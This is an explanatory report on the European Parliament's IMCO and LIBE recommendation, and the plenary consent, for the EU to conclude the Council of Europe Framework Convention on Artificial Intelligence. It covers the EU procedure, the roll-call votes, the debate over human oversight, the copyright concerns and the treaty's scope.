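# The European Parliament committees' backing for EU consent to the Council of Europe AI convention

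## The treaty, the institutions and the EU's steps for joining

On 27 January 2026 two committees of the European Parliament recommended that Parliament consent to the European Union joining the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first binding international treaty specifically on AI. Its parties undertake to keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The two committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), gave their advice in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026).

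The EU completed the remaining steps in under four months. The full Parliament consented on 11 March, and the member states' ministers approved the treaty on the EU's behalf on 21 April. The EU ratified it on 15 May in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The treaty takes effect only once enough other signatories ratify it.

### Similar names, separate institutions

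The Council of Europe, which produced the treaty, is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the EU, and its members include non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. Its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians and is separate from the European Parliament.

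The Council of the EU is the EU institution where ministers from the 27 member states pass laws, usually jointly with the European Parliament, and decide whether the EU enters into treaties. EU citizens directly elect the members of the European Parliament. A third EU institution, the European Commission, proposes laws and normally negotiates treaties for the EU.

Overlapping membership adds to the confusion. Every EU country also belongs to the Council of Europe (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026), but the EU itself does not. The EU took part in the treaty negotiations alongside its member states and has joined the treaty in its own name.

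### How the Council of Europe negotiated the treaty

Work began in 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up an ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible and what it might contain. A Danish-language document on eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU information site, dates the decision to 11 September 2019. CAHAI completed a feasibility study in December 2020, an analysis of its public consultation in June 2021 and a final paper on the possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021.

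A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then took over to negotiate a text. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), the Committee of Ministers told the CAI on 30 June 2022 to move quickly towards a binding instrument, either a convention or a framework convention. It was to focus on general common principles and be open to countries outside the Council of Europe. A framework convention sets principles and general obligations and leaves much of the detail to each party. The CAI's chair then produced a "zero draft", a first text for discussion. It contained principles for all AI systems, whatever their level of risk, and further measures for AI in the public sector and for systems posing "unacceptable" or "significant" risks.

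According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the organisation's 46 member states negotiated it with eleven observer states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The Commission represented the EU, and its delegation included staff from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. International organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO also attended as observers, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

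The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Norway, signed that day along with the EU, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), on EU Monitor.

### The EU's own law on AI

While the CAI was negotiating, the EU was passing its own law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without the need for national laws. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, including certain kinds of "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. High-risk systems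 include those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties for these systems concern data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and monitoring after a system reaches the market. Public authorities and providers of public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before deploying certain high-risk systems. Some other systems have lighter transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most remaining uses carry few or no specific obligations. An amending law negotiated in 2026, the digital omnibus on AI, postpones and changes parts of the Act.

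According to the Council of Europe, the treaty's negotiators took the AI Act into account. The EU's ministers cited the Commission's proposal for the Act as a reason for the EU to take part in the negotiations. The Act also explains why the European Parliament had a veto.

### From negotiating mandate to ratification

The EU took eight formal steps over three and a half years.

| Step | Who acted | Date |
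|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | Council of the EU, on the Commission's recommendation | 21 November 2022 |
| Signature | Commission, with the Council's authorisation | 5 September 2024 |
| Proposal to conclude the treaty | Commission | 3 June 2025 |
| Request for consent | Council of the EU | 29 July 2025 |
| Committee recommendation | IMCO and LIBE | 27 January 2026 |
| Consent | Full Parliament | 11 March 2026 |
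| Conclusion | Council of the EU | 21 April 2026 |
| Ratification | EU, by depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe | 15 May 2026 |

The rules for this sequence are in Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Under it, the Council of the EU makes the main decisions: it authorises negotiations and signature, and concludes the agreement. Parliament has a right to full information at every stage but votes only near the end.

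The Commission asked for permission to negotiate in August 2022, and EU ministers granted it three months later for matters on which only the EU may act. They also required the Commission to consult the working party of national officials on telecommunications and the information society during the talks. Without that permission, the Commission could not have negotiated on the EU's behalf, though the member states would have kept their own seats because they belong to the Council of Europe.

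By signing, the EU showed that it intended to join the treaty, but the treaty did not yet bind it. The ministers authorised the signing by written procedure, without meeting, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 delegations in favour when it closed on 28 August 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) permits signature only "subject to the conclusion" of the treaty at a later date. Věra Jourová, then a Vice-President of the Commission, represented the EU at the ceremony in Vilnius, according to *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

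Article 218 leaves signature to the Council of the EU, so Parliament had no vote on it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrongly described the March 2026 vote as consent to the EU's signature, which had taken place eighteen months earlier. Parliament consented to the *conclusion* of the treaty in its resolution, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026).

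Nine months after signature, the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty. The Council of the EU prepared a draft decision and sent it to Parliament with a request for consent. Parliament gave the file to IMCO and LIBE under a procedure in which two committees draft a single report and vote on it jointly. Each committee appointed a rapporteur to draft the report, and the two rapporteurs were José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha. The committees' role was advisory, so the full Parliament could have consented even if they had recommended refusal.

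If the full Parliament had refused consent, the EU's signature would have remained on the treaty, but the ministers could not lawfully have adopted the decision to conclude it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Powers of the European Parliament* states that "[w]ithout that consent, the agreement cannot proceed".

Parliament has used this power before to block agreements or have them renegotiated. In early 2010 it rejected an agreement giving the United States access to banking data from the SWIFT network, then consented that July after negotiators had improved the data protection terms, according to EPLO's *The role of the European Parliament on International Trade* (2018). According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2013), Parliament postponed a vote in May 2010 on agreements to share airline passenger data with the United States and Australia, asked for new negotiations,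 and approved revised versions in 2011 and 2012. In July 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) over civil liberties concerns, which ended the agreement for the EU.

Of these, the AI treaty would probably have resembled ACTA. The EU could renegotiate the banking and passenger agreements because each had only one other party. ACTA had many parties, and so does the AI treaty, whose text 57 states had already spent two years negotiating. A refusal in 2026 would more likely have kept the EU out than improved the treaty.

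Once Parliament had consented, the decision returned to the ministers of the member states. They had to vote on conclusion, the EU's internal decision to accept the treaty's obligations. This required a qualified majority, normally at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government could block it. On 21 April the ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Union, approved the treaty together with two declarations, one on how the EU will apply it to private companies and other private actors, and one on the territory it covers.

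Conclusion is an internal EU step, whereas ratification is directed at the treaty's other signatories. The EU ratified the treaty by depositing a formal document to tell them that it had accepted the treaty's obligations. *Ratification of international agreements in Member States* (Grosek and Sabbati, 2016) describes ratification as the act by which a party "formally consents to be bound". This wording can mislead readers of EU documents, because "consent" in treaty law is given by the party as a whole, while Parliament's consent is one internal condition for it. The difference between signing and ratifying appears in the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register. In June 2026, the entry gave Canada and Japan a signature date of 11 February 2025 but no ratification date, while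 the EU had dates for both.

The EU's Court of Justice could also halt the process. Before the EU concludes an agreement, Parliament, the Commission, the Council of the EU or any member state may ask the Court whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties.

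### Why Parliament had to consent, and why it could not amend

Parliament's role in treaties corresponds to its role in making law on the same subject, as Mańko (2024) explains in *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*, so it does not have a veto over every treaty. On agreements that concern only foreign and security policy, the other institutions only have to keep Parliament informed. On some others, it gives an opinion that the ministers may disregard.

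Article 218(6)(a) lists five kinds of agreement that need the European Parliament's consent. The first four are association agreements, the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, agreements that set up a specific institutional framework for cooperation, and agreements with important budgetary implications. The AI treaty falls under the fifth, point (v), which covers agreements in fields where the EU makes law either by the "ordinary legislative procedure", in which Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree on a text, or by a special procedure that requires Parliament's consent.

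Whether point (v) applies depends on the treaty's field, which in turn depends on its substantive legal basis, meaning the article of the TFEU that gives the EU power over the subject. In its memorandum on EU Monitor, the Commission cites the Court's case law, under which a measure's main purpose and content determine its legal basis. It says the treaty's scope and aims match those of the AI Act, and many of the treaty's obligations overlap with the Act's more detailed ones. The Act's primary basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for its internal market, so the Commission chose Article 114 for the treaty as well. Laws under Article 114 go through the ordinary legislative procedure, so the treaty needed Parliament's consent.

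In EU law, this human rights treaty thus rests on an article about the internal market. That looks odd and is arguable, since the AI Act has a second legal basis in Article 16, on data protection. But using Article 16 would not have affected Parliament's veto, because it also prescribes the ordinary legislative procedure.

According to the Council of the European Union's guide *Special legislative procedures*, Parliament may approve or reject a proposal under the consent procedure but may not amend it, and the Council may not overrule Parliament's decision. The treaty's text had also been final since May 2024, and no EU institution could rewrite an agreement with dozens of other states by its own vote. The Council could attach declarations that the treaty provides for, but it could not change the articles either.

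Parliament can influence a treaty's wording before the consent vote, while negotiations are still open. Mańko describes a 2010 agreement with the Commission that promises Parliament early information and allows its members to attend negotiations as observers. Article 22 of the AI convention lets parties protect people more strictly than it requires, so members who found the convention too weak could consent to it and still seek tougher rules in EU legislation, where Parliament can table amendments.

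## What the two committees recommended in January 2026

IMCO and LIBE recommended consent by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. Their report, numbered A10-0007/2026, consists of a two-point draft decision and several pages of argument by the two rapporteurs. Only the two points could have legal effect. In the argument, the rapporteurs explain why they wanted the EU to join the treaty and express one reservation, about human oversight of AI.

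### The file's route through Parliament

The Commission opened procedure 2025/0136(NLE), where "NLE" means non-legislative, with its proposal of 3 June 2025. Parliament would give or refuse consent to the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), dated 22 July. The next day, the member states' representatives in Brussels agreed to approve the request for consent in writing, without a meeting. Governments had until noon on 28 July to answer yes or no, according to the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the decision to request the consent* (2025).

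The procedure record in the European Parliament's report gives the dates of the steps that followed and of two committee decisions made before the request.

| Date | Step in Parliament |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | The Budgets Committee decides not to give an opinion |
| 15 July 2025 | The Legal Affairs Committee decides not to give an opinion |
| 29 July 2025 | The Council of the EU requests consent |
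| 12 September 2025 | José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha become co-rapporteurs |
| 23 September 2025 | The Industry, Research and Energy Committee decides not to give an opinion |
| 24 September 2025 | The Culture and Education Committee decides to give its opinion as a letter |
| 6 October 2025 | The plenary hears which committees will handle the file, and that two will do so jointly |
| 2 December 2025 | The Culture and Education Committee adopts its letter |
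| 27 January 2026 | IMCO and LIBE adopt their recommendation |
| 2 February 2026 | IMCO and LIBE submit their report to the full Parliament |

An opinion is advice from a committee with a related interest, and committees may decline to give one. The Legal Affairs Committee, which deals with copyright, declined, so the only committee advice on that subject came from the Culture and Education Committee.

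IMCO and LIBE shared the file because IMCO handles rules for the EU's internal market, which supplied the treaty's legal basis, and LIBE handles fundamental rights and data protection, which make up much of the treaty's content. They had already worked together on the AI Act, jointly debating some 3,000 amendments to it in June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. They were also jointly responsible for the digital omnibus on AI, which revises the AI Act, the main EU law that would implement the treaty. On 18 March 2026, a week after Parliament consented to the treaty, they approved a report on the omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

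The co-rapporteurs came from Parliament's two largest political groups. Cepeda, a Spanish member of IMCO, belongs to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and Cunha, from Portugal, to the centre-right European People's Party.

### The decision and the explanatory statement

In the first of the two points, Parliament "[g]ives its consent to the conclusion of the Convention". In the second, it instructs its President to send its position to the Council of the EU, the Commission, the member states' governments and parliaments, and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. These points were a draft until the full Parliament adopted them unchanged on 11 March.

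The accompanying explanatory statement has no legal force. It places no conditions on Parliament's consent and does not bind the Council of the EU or anyone who later interprets the treaty. The resolution of 11 March does not include it, so members could vote for consent without accepting the co-rapporteurs' reasons.

Parliament's rules required Cepeda and Cunha to list the lobbyists and foreign government representatives whose input they had included in the report. They named Apple and Adigital (Asociación Española de Economía Digital), a Spanish digital industry association. They listed no human rights organisations or foreign governments. Their declaration does not show what either organisation asked for or which passages reflect their input.

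Cepeda met Adigital on 3 September 2025, nine days before his appointment as co-rapporteur, and Apple on 14 October, according to *José Cepeda* (2026) on MP of the Week, a website that republishes Parliament's records. He gave the subjects as "EU Digital strategy" and "Digital infrastructure" and linked neither meeting to the treaty's procedure number, so the entries do not establish that the treaty came up. The committees could recommend only consent or refusal, so lobbyists had little to gain from the decision itself and could have influenced wording only in the explanatory statement.

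### The co-rapporteurs' case for joining

Cepeda and Cunha had to explain why the EU should join a treaty that, in their view, protects people less than EU law already does. They describe the treaty as an "international baseline" and the AI Act and related EU laws as a higher, more detailed standard. The related laws they list include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and EU rules on discrimination, product safety, product liability and political advertising. On this view, joining would require little change within the EU. Szczepanski (2026) likewise concluded in *Council of Europe AI Convention*, a press report on the committees' vote, that the EU could promote a global framework without reopening its own rules.

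The co-rapporteurs mainly argue that the treaty would "anchor" the AI Act in a binding international framework and so strengthen its legitimacy. The treaty would also have benefits outside the EU. The AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, while countries around the world can join the treaty, as the Commission noted in its memorandum on EU Monitor.

Once the treaty is in force, Parliament and the Council of the EU could not amend the AI Act to lower protection below the treaty's requirements without breaching an international obligation. Cepeda and Cunha do not make this argument, although their committees had a proposal to amend the Act before them. The EU could still change much of the Act's detail without breaching the treaty, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report allows parties to meet their obligations through existing laws, administrative measures or even non-binding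 guidance.

Cepeda and Cunha's second argument is that people will accept AI, and companies will adopt it, only if they trust it, and that protecting human rights builds this trust. They add, without citing evidence, that AI systems are of higher quality when developers respect fundamental rights, including data protection. Some safeguards do improve quality, since checking data for bias can also expose errors. But privacy rules may keep developers from using data that would make a system more accurate. The co-rapporteurs insist that developers must have a legal basis under data protection law for using personal data to build AI systems.

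The treaty most clearly supports their argument about elections and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They warn that generative AI can spread manipulative content on a large scale, and they see the treaty as a basis for demanding transparency and accountability from those who develop and use such systems. Article 5 requires parties to take measures that "seek to protect" democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. Article 8 requires parties' transparency measures to cover the identification of AI-generated content. The Council of Europe lists labelling and watermarking as possible methods, subject to their availability and proven effectiveness. It adds that Article 5 does not alter existing standards on freedom of expression, including those for political advertising. The treaty gives governments an agreed reason to require labels, but it does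 not ban deepfakes or tell companies how to label them.

The passage on children has less support in the treaty's text. Cepeda and Cunha highlight chatbots and other AI applications aimed at minors, and say that minors' "psychological, cognitive and emotional vulnerability" calls for strong safeguards. They present the EU's implementation of the treaty as a commitment to prevent manipulative design and unsafe interactions. The treaty's preamble refers to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and Article 18 requires parties to take due account of children's needs and vulnerabilities. But the treaty has no specific rule on chatbots for minors, so detailed protection would have to come from EU or national law. The European Parliament nevertheless repeated the passage in its summary of the plenary vote.

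The co-rapporteurs also present the treaty as a response to security threats, such as automated cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. This claims more than the treaty offers, because Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

### The reservation about human oversight

Cepeda and Cunha stress that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. Their wording closely follows Article 14 of the AI Act. They acknowledge that the treaty "includes no such explicit requirement on human oversight". They offer the AI Act as a model and write that the EU encourages the treaty's other signatories to adopt the same standard, but they do not treat the gap as a reason to refuse consent.

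The nearest provision is Article 8, "Transparency and oversight", which requires parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The treaty text does not require the overseer to be human, and the Council of Europe interprets oversight broadly, with examples including audits, certification, supervisory authorities, public consultation, ethical guidelines and protection for whistleblowers. A country could have several of these without anyone checking individual decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing a system can interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

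The Council of Europe's explanatory report does encourage parties to provide for human oversight under Article 8. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights, and according to the report these "should, for instance, include human oversight", such as a person's review of a decision before or after it takes effect. However, the report is explicitly not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

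Earlier drafts went further. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces how the negotiators removed the requirement:

- In December 2021 CAHAI, the preparatory committee, proposed a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI systems make or inform.
- The zero draft of June 2022 included a right to human review, and also the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of an AI system.
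- By July 2023 the negotiators had dropped the right to human review, and by December 2023 the option of dealing with a human.
- A phrase recognising the importance of human review remained in brackets, but the negotiators deleted it at the final reading.

The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review in March 2024. The following month the Parliamentary Assembly urged the Committee of Ministers to restore a reference to that right, but the ministers adopted the treaty without one. The drafting group met behind closed doors, so there is no public record of its reasons. Amoroso cites press reporting that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the removal as a concession to win signatures from countries outside the Council of Europe.

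Amoroso agrees with the co-rapporteurs that the treaty does not explicitly require human oversight, but he argues that human rights law already does. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate foreseeable risks to people's rights. Amoroso reasons that a person can often catch an AI system's errors because people understand what a decision means, while the systems only detect statistical patterns. He concludes that if technical safeguards cannot replace that judgement, states must require human oversight.

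The argument depends heavily on the claim that technical safeguards are inadequate and will remain so for the foreseeable future, which is a prediction about a fast-changing technology. Amoroso also notes that human oversight often fails. Time pressure, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes can reduce it to rubber-stamping. A court could accept that states must control the risks of AI and still let them choose the means. The negotiators also considered a strict duty and removed it, which makes it harder to read one into the treaty.

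Cepeda and Cunha consider human oversight relevant to the rise of "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web, sending messages and running software, with little human direction. They do not elaborate, but agents are harder to oversee than systems that only make recommendations. A bank employee can review an AI system's loan recommendation before the bank acts on it, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees the result, and some of them may be impossible to undo. Oversight then depends on being able to monitor and stop the system while it is working.

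The Council of Europe comes closest to this in its comments on Article 15, where it writes that human oversight should, where appropriate, ensure that a system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. These comments are only guidance. The AI Act does not fully close the gap either, because its Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. An agent that books travel or writes ordinary software would usually fall outside that category.

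### The Culture Committee's letter

Parliament asked four other committees for an opinion, and only Culture and Education gave one. The committee supported joining the treaty in a letter dated 4 December 2025 and signed by its chair, Nela Riehl. It expected the treaty's rules on equality to help protect cultural and linguistic diversity, and it linked the provisions on public awareness to media literacy and the EU's cultural funding programmes.

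The committee warned that developers of generative AI may use protected works without permission, transparency or payment, which threatens creators' livelihoods and weakens the incentive to produce original work. It argued that creators "must retain full control" over their works, including the right to authorise or prohibit their use as training data. It said the treaty's principles of "legality and accountability" reinforce the laws that protect rights holders.

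The treaty gives this reading only limited support. Its principles for AI activities include accountability but not legality. Article 9 applies accountability to harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and mentions neither copyright nor training data. The Council of Europe also says the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, which would include payment for creators.

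The committee has better support on transparency. In its comments on Article 8, the Council of Europe suggests that developers could document where their data came from and, where appropriate, give the public details of the data used for training. It adds that transparency could help copyright holders "to exercise and enforce their intellectual property rights". A novelist who learns that a company trained a model on her books is better placed to bring a claim, though the claim would rest on copyright law. The Council of Europe also expects governments to balance transparency against other interests, including trade secrets.

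The committee could have based a stronger case on the right to property, which in European human rights law covers intellectual property. Article 4 of the treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with each party's human rights obligations, so a government that gave creators no protection against AI developers might breach that article. But the right to property allows exceptions, and the Council of Europe says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights.

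Full control would also go beyond existing EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, but developers do not need permission from rights holders who have not opted out.

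Cepeda and Cunha did not take up the copyright argument in their explanatory statement. The resolution lists the letter among the documents Parliament considered but does not endorse its contents.

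## How members voted in committee and in plenary, and their reasons

The full Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. About 72% of those voting were in favour, close to the 74% in the two committees six weeks earlier. Nearly all members from the centre-right to the left supported the treaty, and most of the nationalist right opposed it. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), who sit between the centre-right and the nationalist groups, mostly abstained both times.

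### The two roll calls

The committee figures below come from the list of names in the European Parliament's committee report. The plenary figures come from the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's voting records.

| Political group | Committee: for | Against | Abstained | Plenary: for | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
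|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 164 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 116 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 7 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The Left | 6 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ECR (conservative right) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 63 | 4 |
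| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 7 | 21 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-attached members | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **77** | **19** | **8** | **455** | **101** | **74** | **88** |

Consent required a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count as votes cast. If all 74 abstainers had voted against, the treaty would still have passed by 455 to 175. The EPP, S&D and Renew alone supplied 349 votes, more than the 281 members of all other groups who took part.

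Committees roughly mirror the groups' strength in Parliament, so similar results were likely if the groups kept their positions. The share of abstentions rose from 8% in committee to 12% in plenary, mainly because the ECR made up a larger share of those voting (77 of 630, compared with 8 of 104 in committee). Four ECR members missed the plenary vote, while a quarter of the Patriots did.

Individual members were also consistent. Among the 104 who voted in committee, only Branko Grims, a Slovenian member of the EPP, is known to have changed position. He voted against in January and in favour in March, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026). All eight members who abstained in committee abstained again in plenary. Of the other 18 opponents, 15 voted against again and three did not vote. Roberto Vannacci of Italy opposed the treaty both times but was listed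 with the Patriots in January and with Europe of Sovereign Nations in March.

One of the two co-rapporteurs, Paulo Cunha, voted in favour in both committee and plenary. The other, José Cepeda, appears in neither roll call. He also cast no vote in the plenary roll calls immediately before and after the treaty vote, which suggests he was away rather than withholding his support.

Members have two weeks after a session to record that they meant to vote differently, although this does not change the result. The European Parliament lists such corrections for other votes that day but none for the vote on the treaty.

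### National delegations

Members from Poland, Italy and Czechia cast 22% of the votes but 69% of the abstentions. Among both the Polish and the Czech members, fewer than half of those voting supported the treaty.

| Country | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 7 (37%) | 2 (11%) | 10 (53%) |
| Poland | 24 (49%) | 6 (12%) | 19 (39%) |
| Italy | 39 (56%) | 9 (13%) | 22 (31%) |
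| Romania | 22 (79%) | 0 | 6 (21%) |
| France | 36 (62%) | 21 (36%) | 1 (2%) |
| Germany | 76 (84%) | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) |
| **All members voting** | **455 (72%)** | **101 (16%)** | **74 (12%)** |

The Polish and Italian figures reflect the ECR's position. All 19 Polish and 22 Italian abstainers belong to that group, most of the Poles to Law and Justice and most of the Italians to Brothers of Italy. Together they account for nearly two-thirds of the ECR's abstentions. Giuseppe Milazzo was the only Italian ECR member to vote against.

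The ten Czech members who abstained were six Patriots, three ECR members and one non-attached member. The six Patriots, all from the ANO party, broke with their group. Among Patriots from other countries, 55 voted against and only one abstained. In the January committee vote, Jaroslav Bžoch of ANO had already been the only Patriot to abstain.

French members were much more likely to vote against than Parliament as a whole. Seventeen of the 21 French opponents were Patriots and the other four were ECR members. Three Swedish ECR members also voted against, but most of the group abstained. The only ECR members to vote in favour were Sander Smit and Jessika van Leeuwen of the Netherlands and Waldemar Tomaszewski of Lithuania.

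Some opposition came from outside the right-wing groups. Five of the nine non-attached members who voted against belong to Smer, a Slovak party that combines left-wing economic policies with nationalism, and two belong to the Greek Communist Party. João Oliveira, a Portuguese communist, was the only member of The Left to abstain.

### A vote on conclusion, not signature

European Interest mistakenly reported that Parliament had approved the EU's "signature" of the treaty, as did Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework* and Parliament's own announcement, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

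The press release contradicts its own headline, because its background notes list the EU, which signed in September 2024, among the treaty's current signatories. The resolution the European Parliament adopted, P10_TA(2026)0071, refers only to the treaty's conclusion, and the Council of Europe described the vote correctly in its notice.

### Supporters' reasons

Parliament appears not to have debated the treaty on 11 March, the day it voted. Its agenda for that day lists the treaty for a vote but not for debate. *Plenary round-up* (Sochacka, 2026), the parliamentary research service's summary of the session's main business, covers housing, package travel and the EU budget but not the treaty.

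The co-rapporteurs make the fullest case for consent in their explanatory statement, which the press release summarises. Their best argument is that joining would place little new burden on the EU, because its own laws already go further, while the treaty could raise standards in countries where those laws do not apply. The Culture and Education Committee made a similar point in its letter to IMCO and LIBE, calling the treaty "the external dimension of the Union's AI policy". The benefit abroad depends on other countries joining and carrying out their obligations, but the EU would lose little by consenting even if few did.

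This argument and the co-rapporteurs' emphasis on fundamental rights and public trust could both appeal to members who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. The five groups that voted in favour may therefore have agreed on the treaty without agreeing on what EU AI law should look like.

In the same session, according to Sochacka, Parliament also adopted a Legal Affairs Committee report calling for clearer law on copyright and generative AI. Members who shared the Culture Committee's worries about copyright could act on them by voting for that report.

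### Opponents and abstainers

It is unclear why 101 members voted against the treaty and 74 abstained. The roll calls list votes without reasons, the committees' report includes no dissenting statement, and the press release covers only the co-rapporteurs' position. Parliament's rules allow members to explain their votes after a plenary vote, so some may have done so.

Other votes that day show that a blanket objection to the EU making international agreements does not explain the opposition to the AI treaty. Immediately after voting on the treaty, Parliament consented to an agreement between the EU and Ecuador on police cooperation against serious crime and terrorism. According to the European Parliament, every member of the ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations who took part voted in favour. The rapporteur was Matthieu Valet, a French member of the Patriots who had opposed the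 AI treaty in both committee and plenary.

The ECR Group has published its views on a related file, the digital omnibus on AI. In *ECR backs AI omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push*, the group welcomes efforts to make the AI Act clearer and more workable and calls for further changes to support innovation and investment. In the same piece, Piotr Müller, who followed the omnibus for the group in IMCO and abstained on the treaty both times, said the group had backed the omnibus because "Europe cannot afford further delays", but that the compromise did not go far enough. He was not discussing the treaty, and wanting more business-friendly AI rules would not by itself explain why his group abstained instead of voting against.

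There was a reasonable case against consent, whether or not opponents relied on it. If EU law already protects people better than the treaty, joining adds little protection inside the EU but makes it harder to relax the rules later. Parliament and the Council of the EU can amend the AI Act themselves but would need other countries' agreement to change the treaty. However, the treaty's obligations are broad, which weakens this objection.

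A member could also have objected that the treaty is too weak. It does not explicitly require human oversight, and it lets governments choose how to address the risks from private companies' use of AI. But refusing consent would not have strengthened the treaty on either point. All 47 Greens who voted, and 42 of the 43 members of The Left, supported it.

Members could not propose amendments, so abstaining was the only way to express a reservation without opposing the treaty. A member could reasonably have abstained because they accepted the treaty's aims but doubted its value to the EU, or because they wanted stronger protection but did not want to block the treaty, and the roll call does not distinguish between the two.

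## Which AI activities the treaty covers

A government that joins the treaty must apply all of it to most of its own uses of AI, but can choose how to deal with AI that private companies use for their own purposes. That choice was the most disputed part of the negotiations, along with the exemption for national security. Under Articles 2 and 3, whether the treaty covers an activity depends on five questions:

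1. Is the technology an AI system?
2. Is the activity part of the system's lifecycle?
3. Could the activity interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law?
4. Is the person or body carrying it out a public authority, a private body acting for one, or another private actor?
5. Does an exclusion apply?

### AI systems, their lifecycle and their possible effects

The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and may influence a physical or virtual environment. A program that learns from old cases which forms tend to be fraudulent makes this kind of inference because it works out part of the rule itself, whereas one that rejects every unsigned form follows a rule that a person wrote. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also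 contrasts AI with simpler software based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

The negotiators took the treaty's definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023, because they wanted laws in different countries to use the same terms. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the definition also matches the one in the AI Act. Parties may make the definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow it.

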